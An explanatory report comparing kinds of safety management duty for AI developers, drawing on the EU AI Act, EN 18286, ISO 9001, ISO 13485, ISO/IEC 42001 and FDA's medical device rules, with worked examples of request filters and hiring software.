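# Should AI safety management duties stay fixed or rise as capabilities grow?

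## Safety management duties and the different ways they can rise

A safety management duty is an obligation to run an organised, documented process for finding and reducing the risks of a product or activity. Employers, railways and aircraft makers have long worked under such duties, and lawmakers are now extending them to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act imposes one on providers of high-risk AI systems. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework.

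Safety management duties differ in what they require over time. Some require a company to keep a list of safeguards in place, and some to keep its safety management process working. Others require it to keep improving, to match the best practice in its industry, or to add protection when a model reaches a certain level of ability. For many products, the difference hardly matters from year to year. For example, a lift that passed its inspection last year does the same job this year. The difference matters more for AI because a developer's next model may do things that no earlier model could, and people who want to misuse it learn new methods.

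### Management systems and the plan-do-check-act cycle

A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures, checks and reviews by which an organisation pursues an objective such as quality or safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) similarly defines it as the "interrelated or interacting elements" with which an organisation sets policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them, a definition reproduced in ERA's *Management system*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. Such systems are ordinary. *Managing for health and safety* (2013), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that every firm has one of some kind for its payroll.

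Suppose a developer uses a second, smaller model to filter requests to its chatbot, blocking those that seem to seek help with breaking into computer systems. Last year's tests showed that the filter was adequate, because it stopped most such requests and the chatbot was too weak to help much with the rest. The filter is a safeguard, and the management system around it consists of the person responsible for the filter, the schedule of tests, the meeting where the results are reported, and the rule on who may delay a release when the results are bad.

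Most management systems follow a cycle of four steps, and HSE sets them out for workplaces in a form that carries over easily.

- **Plan.** The company decides what it wants to achieve, who is responsible and how it will measure success. Here it might decide that the filter must block 95 of every 100 hostile requests in a test set.
- **Do.** It assesses and ranks its risks, installs the filter and trains the staff who look after it.
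- **Check.** It measures how well the filter controls the risk, and it investigates incidents and near misses.
- **Act.** Managers review the results, learn from them and revise the plan.

HSE advises companies to go through the cycle more than once when they develop a new product or make any change, and a new model is both. HSE's *Act*, a page of advice for company boards, recommends a formal review at least once a year. It also advises boards to consider an immediate review after major shortcomings or events. A developer that releases a model every few months and holds only the yearly review would release two or three models between reviews.

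HSE also warns that paperwork "on its own" is a poor measure of performance, and that focusing too much on formal documents distracts people from controlling the risks.

### Audit, certification and legal enforcement

An audit is a systematic, independent collection of evidence to find out how far an organisation meets a set of criteria, roughly as defined in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft of European standard EN 18286. According to ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?*, a short guide to management system standards, first-party audits are internal, while second-party audits (typically by a customer) and third-party audits are external. Only a third-party audit can lead to certification.

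ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Other companies do that, and accreditation bodies may vouch for them, though a certifier can lawfully work without accreditation. Certification is a legal or contractual condition of doing business in some industries and a selling point in others.

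Legal enforcement differs from both because a public authority can compel or punish. Laws vary in how closely they tie compliance to a standard. British employers do not have to follow HSE's guide, but those who do will normally do enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may refer to it. The EU ties the two more closely. Under its AI Act, anyone who conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A harmonised standard is written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, and the presumption applies only if the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. The first for the AI Act, on quality management, came out in October 2026, ahead of high-risk rules that start to apply in December 2027. By then the Commission had requested no standard for general-purpose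 models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their developers can instead sign a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption.

California, by contrast, enforces the frameworks that developers write for themselves. SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

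Auditors, certifiers and courts all compare conduct with a text. If the text doesn't specify a level of risk, they can't enforce one, however strict they are.

### What the standard definitions leave out

Management standards rely mostly on two terms, effectiveness and continual improvement. The draft of EN 18286 defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved" and continual improvement as "recurring activity to enhance performance", where performance is a "measurable result". CEN-CENELEC took the definitions of both terms from ISO's common text for management standards, so the wording is not specific to AI.

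Neither definition specifies a level of risk. Effectiveness compares results with a plan. If the developer planned to block 95 requests in 100 and blocks 95, its system is fully effective, no matter what the five that get through can now accomplish. Risk counts only if the planned results include it. Continual improvement is even looser, since the measurable result might be how quickly staff answer complaints. Read literally, its definition covers activity meant to improve performance, even if performance does not improve.

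The same draft refers to risk levels elsewhere. It defines "risk control" as a process that reduces risks to specified levels or keeps them there, and a separate clause has providers review each AI system so that its risks "continue to be acceptable", as determined by the provider's own risk management system. The two terms themselves don't include a risk level, so a duty based on them alone doesn't either.

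### Wording, safeguards and protection

The wording of a duty, the safeguards in place, and the protection people actually get can each stay fixed or rise, and people can easily confuse them when they talk about "fixed" and "rising" duties. The protection people get depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards.

A safety rule can stay fixed while the safeguards needed to meet it increase, as in aviation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit on catastrophic failures, which dates from 1988 and is less than one per billion flight hours. The limit has not changed, but an aircraft design that brings a new hazard needs a new safeguard to keep the same level of protection. Conversely, a rule may require a company to improve its safeguards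 every year, and the company may do so, yet people may end up less protected because the hazard grew faster.

### Five kinds of duty and one stronger model

Suppose the developer now finishes a stronger model that uses the same filter. When a request gets past the filter, the new model gives a working answer where the old one gave a vague or faulty one. What must the developer do?

A fixed-measure duty requires named safeguards, such as keeping a filter switched on, whatever happens to the risk. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, is close to this type. It is a recommended national standard for generative AI services, in effect since November 2025. Providers must screen users' input with keywords, classifiers and other means, and at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed kinds of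 risk. Providers must also reassess safety in-house after important model updates, and a reference appendix describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the provider updates every week. But the 90 percent threshold does not change as the model gets stronger, and the other 10 percent of outputs may contain whatever the stronger model can produce.

A maintain-effectiveness duty requires the developer to keep its management system meeting its set objectives, but not to exceed them. What the developer must do as capabilities grow therefore depends on how the objective is worded, and two companies under the same legal wording can have very different duties. If the objective is to block 95 of 100 requests in a test set, the developer complies as long as its filter still blocks 95 when the test is rerun. If the objective is that no user should get more help with an intrusion than public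 sources offer, the same filter fails once a more capable model gives users more help than that, and the developer must strengthen it.

Under a continual-improvement duty, the developer must keep improving the performance of its management system even after meeting its objectives. ISO 9001, the best-known quality standard, contains such a requirement, and kaizen, a Japanese approach of frequent small improvements, is based on a similar idea. The developer might retrain the filter on attacks that succeeded against the new model, which would help. It might just as well reduce how often the filter blocks harmless requests by mistake, or answer complaints faster. These are real, measurable improvements, but they do not make a successful attack any less harmful.

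A state-of-the-art duty requires a developer to match the best established practice among its peers. If other companies have moved to filters that read whole conversations, it must follow, but it can comply with an inadequate filter if nobody has one that can handle models this strong. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the leading practices of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median but still only about half the benchmark. Stelling and colleagues chose the benchmark themselves, and the scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

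The remaining kind is the capability-triggered duty, which requires the developer to add specified safeguards once a model reaches a defined level of ability. Before release, the developer tests the new model on a set of intrusion tasks. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must first add a stronger filter and perhaps identity checks on users, but if it falls just short, last year's filter is enough. Of the five duties, only this one explicitly refers to what the model can do. It relies on somebody having chosen the right threshold and safeguards in advance, and it does not account for changes outside the model. If attackers find new methods or build better tools around the same model, the safeguards need updating even though the model has not crossed a threshold.

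### What must be held constant, and who checks

Campos and colleagues describe a relation among three terms, and comparing these duties depends on it. The risk tolerance is the level of risk that the developer must not exceed, preferably stated as a probability and a severity over a period of time. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as the share of intrusion tasks that the model completes. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of hostile requests that the filter stops. Any two of these determine the third. If the tolerance stays constant while the model's abilities grow, the minimum strength of the safeguards must grow too. If the safeguards cannot get stronger, the developer must limit the model's capabilities or accept more risk. Campos and colleagues think developers at the frontier are often in this position,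 where few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

Without a stated risk tolerance, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less adequate, even though the management system may appear to improve. Suppose a developer raises its blocking rate from 95 to 96 percent while each harmful answer that gets through becomes twice as harmful. If the number of attempts stays the same, expected harm rises by 60 percent, although the annual review records an improvement.

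Calling a duty fixed or rising therefore explains little unless it is clear what must be held constant or improved, and who checks it. The frameworks give little detail on the first point. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. They observe that developers currently set it implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

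DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, lists four responsibilities that the EU's code of practice requires providers to define and allocate within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read in 2025, seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. If a framework states no risk tolerance, an auditor could confirm that the filter performs as planned, but she would have no figure by which to judge whether the plan still suits the model.

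## Duties to keep a management system effective

For more than twenty years, ISO 13485 has required makers of medical devices to run a quality management system and keep it effective. ISO 9001, the general standard on which it is based, also requires continual improvement. The draft of Europe's first quality management standard for AI covered improvement, but the scope of the final text leaves it out.

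### Why medical devices have their own standard

ISO first published ISO 13485 in 1996 as a supplement that manufacturers had to read together with ISO 9001. It later became a separate standard, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the rule that made it binding in the United States. In 2000, ISO rewrote ISO 9001 to require companies to keep improving the effectiveness of their management systems. The 2003 edition of ISO 13485 required them only to maintain that effectiveness. According to its scope clause, it left out ISO 9001 requirements that were not appropriate as regulatory requirements.

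That brief explanation gives no reason why improvement would be inappropriate, but FDA's handling of another clause suggests one. ISO 13485 has rules on looking after customers' property, and FDA announced that it would not enforce them where they go beyond the safety and effectiveness of the device. A general duty to improve would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Since any measurable result counts, a manufacturer could comply by shortening its delivery times, which a safety regulator has no reason to demand.

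Regulators also influenced the current edition, published in 2016. Hoxey, a former chair of the ISO committee responsible, explains in *Expert Commentary on BS EN ISO 13485:2016* that it kept the clause order of an older ISO 9001 partly because regulatory authorities had not agreed to a major restructuring. However, the 2016 edition strengthened the duty to maintain the system. When managers review the system, they must now identify changes needed to keep it suitable and adequate as well as effective. These additions matter because a system can achieve everything in its plan and still be inadequate if the plan misses a new hazard.

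### How FDA treated the difference

FDA's Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and replaced most of a 1996 regulation. FDA sorted the public's comments on it into 83 numbered groups, and none mentions continual improvement. One commenter wanted FDA to adopt only the key parts of the standard's introduction, which includes a passage on the standard's relationship with ISO 9001. FDA adopted the whole introduction and did not discuss the difference.

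FDA made the change because it considered ISO 13485 substantially similar to its own regulation, and many manufacturers already had to follow both. It estimated that a single set of requirements would save a net total of about $532 million a year. The rule shows that a large safety regulator is willing to rely on a duty to maintain effectiveness, but not that FDA compared this duty with a duty to improve and found it better.

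In one of FDA's examples, a moulding process normally rejects 5 percent of the parts it makes. If the rate rises to 10 percent, the manufacturer must investigate, because a departure from the normal rate triggers the duty. A manufacturer that stays at 5 percent for ten years does not have to investigate, although under a continual-improvement duty an auditor might ask why the rate never fell.

New information can also make the baseline unacceptable. FDA interprets ISO 13485 as requiring manufacturers to review and update their risk documents when they discover an unforeseen risk or learn something that changes their view of a known one. They must then make sure they have appropriate controls. So a manufacturer may have to do more even if its factory performs as before.

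FDA will not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspection, partly because it does not oversee most of the organisations that issue them. It also ended an exemption that had let companies withhold management reviews and internal audit reports from inspectors. Several commenters feared that these reports would become less complete or less useful. FDA replied that manufacturers already show them to other regulators and auditors, which answers the complaint about burden better than the one about candour. A company should use its management review to admit when one of its objectives no longer makes sense, and managers may hesitate to write that down for an inspector to read.

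### "Improvement" in the draft and final EN 18286

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models fall under separate rules. Providers can follow the standard EN 18286 to comply with Article 17.

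The October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* was inconsistent about whether providers had to improve their quality management systems. Its scope covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of such a system. Clause 4.1 stated that the provider "shall" continually improve the system, which in standards is a requirement, but clause 10.3, headed "Improvement", stated only that the provider "should", which is a recommendation.

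The scope of the final text mentions only definition, implementation and maintenance. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, uses the same words. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from an online standards shop, shows the change by printing the new scope above a sample of the old draft. Yet the shop's overview still lists "improving" among the standard's subjects. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from Britain's national standards body, BSI, also describes requirements and guidance for "continually improving" the system. A company that relied on the shop's or BSI's description would expect a duty that the official scope no longer mentions.

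A scope statement describes what a standard covers but does not itself impose duties, so later clauses could still recommend improvement. However, the committee probably would not have deleted the word if improvement had remained a central requirement.

CEN-CENELEC's announcement gives no reason for the deletion. The most likely one is that Article 17 doesn't require continual improvement. It lists thirteen things that a quality management system must include, such as test procedures and incident reporting, and improvement is not among them. A harmonised standard is supposed to help companies meet the law, and a requirement that goes further gives them extra work without extra legal protection. The draft's table matching its clauses to the Act included clause 4.1, because it contains the basic duty to have a system, but nothing from clause 10, which covered review and improvement.

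The draft's definition of quality also makes a duty to keep improving much less meaningful. ISO's general vocabulary treats quality as a matter of degree, in which a product can fulfil its requirements more or less well. The drafters deliberately removed the words "degree of" and tied quality to regulatory requirements alone. Adam Leon Smith notes in his overview of the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, that this surprises people unfamiliar with regulatory quality systems. Under this definition, a provider that fully complies with the Act has no higher level of quality to reach.

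### When Article 17 starts to apply

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies keep the presumption of conformity only while the standard stays on the Journal's list, so the Commission can end the presumption by removing the standard.

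The EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 17 now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring. For AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

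The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. National authorities were also late to set up the bodies that supervise and assess providers.

### How the review loop works

A duty to keep a management system effective depends on the company noticing when the system becomes less effective. The draft of EN 18286 set out in some detail how a provider should do this. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. One of its objectives is that the shortlisting rates for qualified women and qualified men differ by at most three percentage points on a test set of past applications.

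After the sale, the company has to monitor the software for as long as anyone uses it. It collects complaints, logs and reports from employers, and uses indicators to track how well its safeguards work. If this information suggests that a risk is no longer acceptable, the company must act, even if the risk is new and nobody planned for it.

The company must also review the whole management system at planned intervals, which the draft does not specify, using clear and measurable criteria. The review covers the objectives as well as the results, so managers should ask whether three points is still the right limit and whether the test set still resembles real applications. They must also check periodically whether the law has changed.

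A company must carry out an extra review when the investigation of a serious incident finds the management system or its measures inadequate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident alone does not require an extra review. For example, if the company investigates a case of discrimination and concludes that the employer misused the software, the company can wait for the next planned review.

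Top management must also make someone responsible for monitoring the "technological and regulatory state of the art" where certain other clauses depend on it, including those on risk management and on monitoring after sale. This is weaker than a duty to match the state of the art. If competitors find a better way to test for bias, the person responsible has to know about it, but the clause does not oblige the company to adopt it.

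Each review ends with a record of what must change, including "any improvement needed to maintain the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of the system. Under this wording, which is close to what Hoxey describes for medical devices, a company can have a duty to improve without a duty of continual improvement. If the gap between men and women grows to five points, the company must improve its software or its safeguards until the gap is back within the limit, but it doesn't have to reduce a gap that stays at two points.

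The company must also assess whether its processes need a review when it brings a new AI system under its management system or substantially modifies an existing one. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the company did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the model inside the software with a much stronger one could qualify, but greater ability alone does not make a change substantial. The draft also lets providers describe certain changes in advance, with numerical limits for accepting the results, which suits software that keeps learning after its release.

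### Article 9 and the "continuous iterative process"

Article 17 makes risk management part of the quality management system, and Article 9 defines it as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the whole life of the AI system and needs regular review and updating. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks and estimates how serious they are in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It then adds what it has learned from monitoring after the sale and adopts measures against the risks it has found. It repeats these steps when the facts change. The remaining risk must be acceptable.

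This makes the duty less static than the word "maintain" suggests. Suppose a company uses hiring software trained on text that people wrote themselves. Job applicants then start writing their applications with chatbots, and monitoring shows that the software now ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Neither the software nor the law has changed, but the risk is different from the one the company assessed. Article 9 therefore requires a new assessment and, if the remaining risk is no longer acceptable, stronger measures.

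Better technology can also raise the requirement. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If researchers find a practical way to halve the gap, further risk reduction becomes feasible, and a company that reviews its risks honestly would have to consider the new method. The Act therefore requires more than maintenance here, although it never mentions continual improvement.

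How far the duty rises in practice depends on the provider's judgement. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate technical information. For most high-risk systems, as Smith points out, the provider checks its own quality management system. The company that set the objective therefore usually decides whether it is still good enough. The exception is certain biometric systems, for which an outside body must examine whether the provider's procedures keep the quality management system adequate and effective, and then continue to supervise it.

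### Arguments for a duty to maintain

The best argument for this design is that an inspector can apply it. She can compare the latest test results with the three-point limit and reach a verdict that another inspector would probably share. Under a duty to improve, she would have to decide how much improvement is enough, over what period and in which respect, and the company could reasonably complain that it could not have known her answer in advance. CEN-CENELEC's news item *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified". It also reports that the European consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to the standard, argued for clear requirements.

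Smith adds that a harmonised standard must not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider. He contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, which lets an organisation select from a list of controls. A duty to improve in whatever respect the company chooses would be hard to reconcile with that principle. However, the same is true of letting providers set their own quality objectives, which the draft does. It requires the objectives to be verifiable and to take the law into account, which limits the choice but still leaves providers some.

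Legal certainty is a related advantage, which CEN-CENELEC emphasises in its announcement. A company that complies today can expect to comply tomorrow unless something relevant changes. That makes it easier to plan, sign contracts and justify the cost of compliance to investors. A duty to keep a system effective also protects companies that start from a high level. Under a strict duty to improve, a provider that had already reduced a risk to almost nothing could be in breach, while a careless competitor could comply by making easy gains.

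Article 17 lets small providers adapt their systems to suit their size, as long as they respect the level of protection that the Act requires. According to Smith, the drafters tried to avoid requirements that would be unsuitable for small companies. A firm of ten people can probably run a monitoring scheme and a yearly review, but it would struggle to document new gains every year as well. Yet the draft's table marks the paragraph on proportionality as "not covered", so a small company that adopts a lighter system cannot rely on the standard to show that its simplifications are ones Article 17 allows.

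### When objectives go out of date

The design's weak point is that a company can keep meeting an objective that has become meaningless. In the hiring software example, suppose the company reruns the same test set every quarter, using applications from before chatbots became common. The gap on that test set remains at two points, but it is nine points on the applications that employers now receive. The management system is still effective by definition, because it achieves its planned results, and the reports to management show no cause for concern.

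The review loop gives the company several chances to catch this. The company might notice the gap in its monitoring data, or the person who follows the state of the art might read that old test sets have become unreliable. Managers might also question the objective at the next review. A company that did none of this for years would probably violate both Article 9 and the draft's requirement to review and update its objectives regularly. But someone has to recognise that the objectives are outdated, and a good test result gives no one a reason to check.

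Complaints and incidents won't always reveal a problem. When a device fails in a hospital, staff may well notice and report it. But a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software ranked her, let alone how it ranked the men who applied. Misuse by skilled attackers can be just as hard to see, because successful attackers have good reason to hide it. If a company relies on complaints to find harms like these, it will react late, so it has to search for problems actively.

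If the company doesn't update its objectives, the authorities can raise the requirements, but the history of medical devices suggests that this takes years. In 1990, after finding that faulty design caused a significant share of recalls, the US Congress allowed FDA to require controls on the design process. FDA issued the rule in 1996 and made its next major revision in 2024. That revision adopted the March 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which became binding almost ten years after it was published. The regulation specifies that edition, so if ISO publishes a new one, FDA will have to evaluate it and, if it wants the changes to apply, amend the regulation.

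Europe has moved faster with AI, but still more slowly than the technology. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The draft on quality management reached public consultation in October 2025, and providers need not comply with Article 17 until December 2027 at the earliest. A developer that releases a model every few months could release a dozen or more in that time. This delay is tolerable if the standard describes only the process and leaves each company to update the numbers. It would be much worse if the standard fixed the numbers. The committee's choice to specify only the process therefore makes sense, but it leaves providers mostly responsible for keeping up through their own reviews.

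Lawmakers can reduce that dependence by stating the result they want. The 2026 amendment does this by banning AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under its preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A provider whose filter still passes last year's test would not meet this standard if users can now get past it easily. The EU could write the rule this way because it targeted a single, recognisable harm. Article 17 has to work for both hiring software and power grids, and for most of their risks the Act lets the provider decide what result is good enough.

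## Duties to improve continually

ISO 9001 goes further than the quality standards for medical devices and high-risk AI by requiring a company to keep improving its quality management system even if it has achieved everything in its quality plan. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, contains the same duty. Laws on railways, offshore oil and aviation use similar words, though not always with the same meaning.

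### How the duty entered ISO 9001

The 1994 edition of ISO 9001 required companies to take corrective action to remove the causes of faults they had found, and preventive action to remove the causes of faults they could foresee. A company that found neither kind could leave its system alone. The 2000 edition added a separate requirement for improvement. Subclause 8.5.1, quoted in *Improvement loop advances quality but needs more work*, required companies to "continually improve the effectiveness" of the quality management system through the quality policy, objectives, audit results, data analysis, corrective and preventive action, and management review.

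Continual improvement is a loop. Suppose a parts supplier has a policy of punctual delivery. Managers turn it into an objective, such as delivering 95 percent of orders within five days. Audits and delivery data show where orders are delayed, staff remove the causes, and managers review the results and set the next objective. Even if the supplier reaches 95 percent every month and has no failure to correct, it must keep repeating these steps.

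The duty applies to the management system, and only indirectly to the product. A supplier that trains its internal auditors better has improved its system even if the parts it makes are no better. Since 2015 the duty has covered the system's suitability and adequacy as well as its effectiveness, so a company must also ask whether the system still fits the company's circumstances and covers enough.

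### What the 2026 edition changed

ISO (2026) launched the sixth edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. Its main duty is almost unchanged. The final draft, in ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), requires a company to "establish, implement, maintain and continually improve" its system. Top management must promote continual improvement and commit to it in the quality policy, and the company must provide the resources for it.

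Clause 10.1 of ISO 9001:2026, which covers improvement, combines two older clauses, according to *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, a comparison by the consultancy Advisera. It explicitly adds monitoring and measurement to the information that a company must use when looking for opportunities to improve. The resulting actions include improving products and processes, addressing future needs, and preventing or reducing undesired effects. Advisera lists the new clause among the major changes, but its description suggests that the change is modest, since the 2015 edition already required companies to improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of their quality management systems.

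A new requirement elsewhere in the standard may matter more in practice. A company that changes its quality management system must now consider how to monitor and evaluate whether the change worked. Under the 2015 edition, a company could more easily introduce a procedure, record it as an improvement and never find out whether it helped.

ISO also changed how it describes continual improvement. The August 2025 draft, which CEN's *Quality management systems* (2026) reproduces, listed breakthrough change and innovation as forms of improvement "in addition to continual improvement". The final draft treats them as ways of pursuing continual improvement. A developer that replaces its request filter with a completely different safeguard would therefore be improving continually in ISO's sense, even though it made one large change instead of many small ones. But the passage is in the introduction,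 so it doesn't oblige anyone to make large changes.

Companies will adopt the new edition slowly. Global ACI (2026), which coordinates the bodies that accredit certifiers, has set a three-year transition period. Accredited certifiers may still issue new certificates under the 2015 edition until the end of March 2028.

### What an auditor accepts as proof

*Melhoria* (2016), a guidance paper on improvement from the ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group, says that an auditor could hardly ever report a company for improving too little. But a company with no policy or objectives for improvement clearly fails to meet the standard. Finding no evidence of improvement anywhere may also indicate that the company's quality policy does not meet it.

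The group's example is a supplier to the aircraft industry. Reducing its share of defective deliveries from 50 to 40 percent would be a large improvement, but the result would hardly be acceptable, because the industry norm is zero. A supplier that aims to go from 0.50 to 0.40 percent is much closer to the norm. The auditor is judging the supplier by the standard of its market and learns little from the amount of improvement. A supplier that already delivers no defective parts cannot improve on this measure, so the group suggests that it set goals for efficiency and competitiveness instead. A safety regulator would find that a disappointing use of a duty to improve.

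An auditor can still check whether the company's improvement work makes sense. Suppose a company wants to reduce complaints by 30 percent and finds that half of them concern late deliveries. The auditor should look for evidence that the company monitors and analyses its scheduling. The company doesn't need an improvement target for every process at once. If it misses a realistic target, management must consider the result at its review but may adjust the target, so a miss is not automatically a breach.

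These papers come from the ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group, an informal group of auditors and other experts. ISO does not endorse them, and the group warns that its guidance is not definitive. But Munro (2025), a working auditor, describes requirements that are similarly easy to meet. In *Using Internal Auditing to Verify Continual Improvement Effectiveness*, he notes that under the 2015 edition only the policy had to be in writing. He expected the new edition to require some record of improvement opportunities in the management review. One small company he audited kept a spreadsheet of refurbished buildings, new machines and staff training, sorted into finished, current and future projects. Munro thought this list should "easily satisfy" the coming requirement. Such a list shows that the company has been active, but an auditor would need measurements from before and after each project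 to know whether its performance had improved.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 would add for a frontier developer

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Like ISO 9001, it requires them to continually improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of their management system. It also requires them to assess risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and societies. Frontier developers already use the standard. Anthropic, for example, announced its certification in January 2025.

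Most of what the standard requires after a developer trains a stronger model comes from clauses other than the improvement clause. For the developer whose filter must block 95 of every 100 hostile requests in a test set, a new model that gives attackers much better answers is a significant change, so the developer must reassess the risk and treat any risk it finds unacceptable. A well-written duty to maintain effectiveness would require the same.

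The difference appears when the assessment finds no problem. Under a maintain-effectiveness duty, managers can see that a filter still blocks 95 requests, conclude that the system works and close the review. Under ISO/IEC 42001, they must also look for something to improve and provide the resources to do it, and they should be able to show the results at the next audit. This is useful because people otherwise have no reason to question an objective when results are good. A team looking for improvements might read a sample of the requests that the filter let through last month and discover that attackers now split a harmful task into ten harmless-looking questions, which the test set doesn't contain.

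But the team might also spend the year redesigning its incident form, since the clause does not require a developer to start with its most serious risk. The developer also decides which activities the management system covers. It could obtain a certificate for its public chatbot and leave out the more capable models that its researchers use internally, as long as the stated scope is accurate. Certifiers normally visit only once a year during a three-year cycle, so several new models may come out between visits.

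An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives outsiders some evidence that a developer regularly looks for weaknesses in its safety management. It is much weaker evidence that the developer's models are becoming safer, or that they are as safe as they were a year ago.

### Kaizen, step by step

Kaizen is a form of continual improvement in which a company's staff improve their own work in small steps and make each successful change the new standard. Japanese manufacturers developed it after the Second World War, with Toyota as the best-known example, and the consultant Masaaki Imai made it famous abroad with his 1986 book *Kaizen*.

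Suppose an AI developer employs reviewers who read conversations that the filter has flagged and decide whether to suspend the user's account.

1. The team sets a standard way of working. Every reviewer takes the oldest alert first, follows the same checklist and closes each alert within four hours.
2. The team measures the results. Over two weeks, reviewers close 30 of 200 alerts late.
3. The team looks for the cause. Of the 30 late alerts, 24 were in languages that nobody on the shift could read, so they waited for a colleague. Toyota teaches its staff to ask "why" several times in a row, because the first answer (here, "we were busy") often hides a more useful one.
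4. The team changes the method on a small scale. For two weeks, one shift adds a machine translation to every such alert, and its share of late alerts falls from 15 to 4 percent.
5. The team makes the change the new standard. It rewrites the checklist and trains the other shifts, and the next round starts from 4 percent.

The first step matters more than it seems to, because if every reviewer worked in her own way, the team could not tell whether the translations had helped or the trial shift just had faster people. The last step maintains the improvement after those people leave.

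ISO 9001 covers much of this. It requires companies to define their processes, measure how they perform, remove the causes of failures and plan changes, and the new edition adds the check on whether a change worked. A team that followed the five steps would have most of the records an auditor wants. However, the duty of corrective action starts only when something fails to meet a requirement. If the team's limit were two days instead of four hours, there might be no late alerts, and only the vaguer duty to improve would give anyone a reason to look for the language problem.

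The rest depends on staff and managers. Reviewers have to mention that they leave certain alerts for a colleague, and they won't if their manager treats every late alert as a personal failing. The manager also has to give them time to trace 30 alerts while new ones arrive. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team can't fix the problem quickly. The cord is easy to install and easy for an auditor to see, but whether workers dare to pull it depends on how supervisors reacted the last time.

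The 2026 edition of ISO 9001 moves slightly in this direction. It requires top management to promote a "quality culture" and staff to be aware of it. An auditor can ask employees whether they have heard of the quality culture, but will find it harder to learn whether they would report bad news. The auditor can also underestimate how much an organisation does to improve. Munro finds that some managers and engineers can't answer when he asks how they apply continual improvement, although he thinks virtually all organisations use some of its tools, often without recognising them.

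### The same words in safety law

The EU's Railway Safety Directive of 2016 requires member states to ensure that railway safety is "generally maintained and, where reasonably practicable, continuously improved", taking technical and scientific progress into account. This duty falls on governments and concerns the overall level of safety, so a single railway company's safety could worsen for a year without putting its country in breach. The directive doesn't define "reasonably practicable". In British safety law, where the phrase is much older, a company may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

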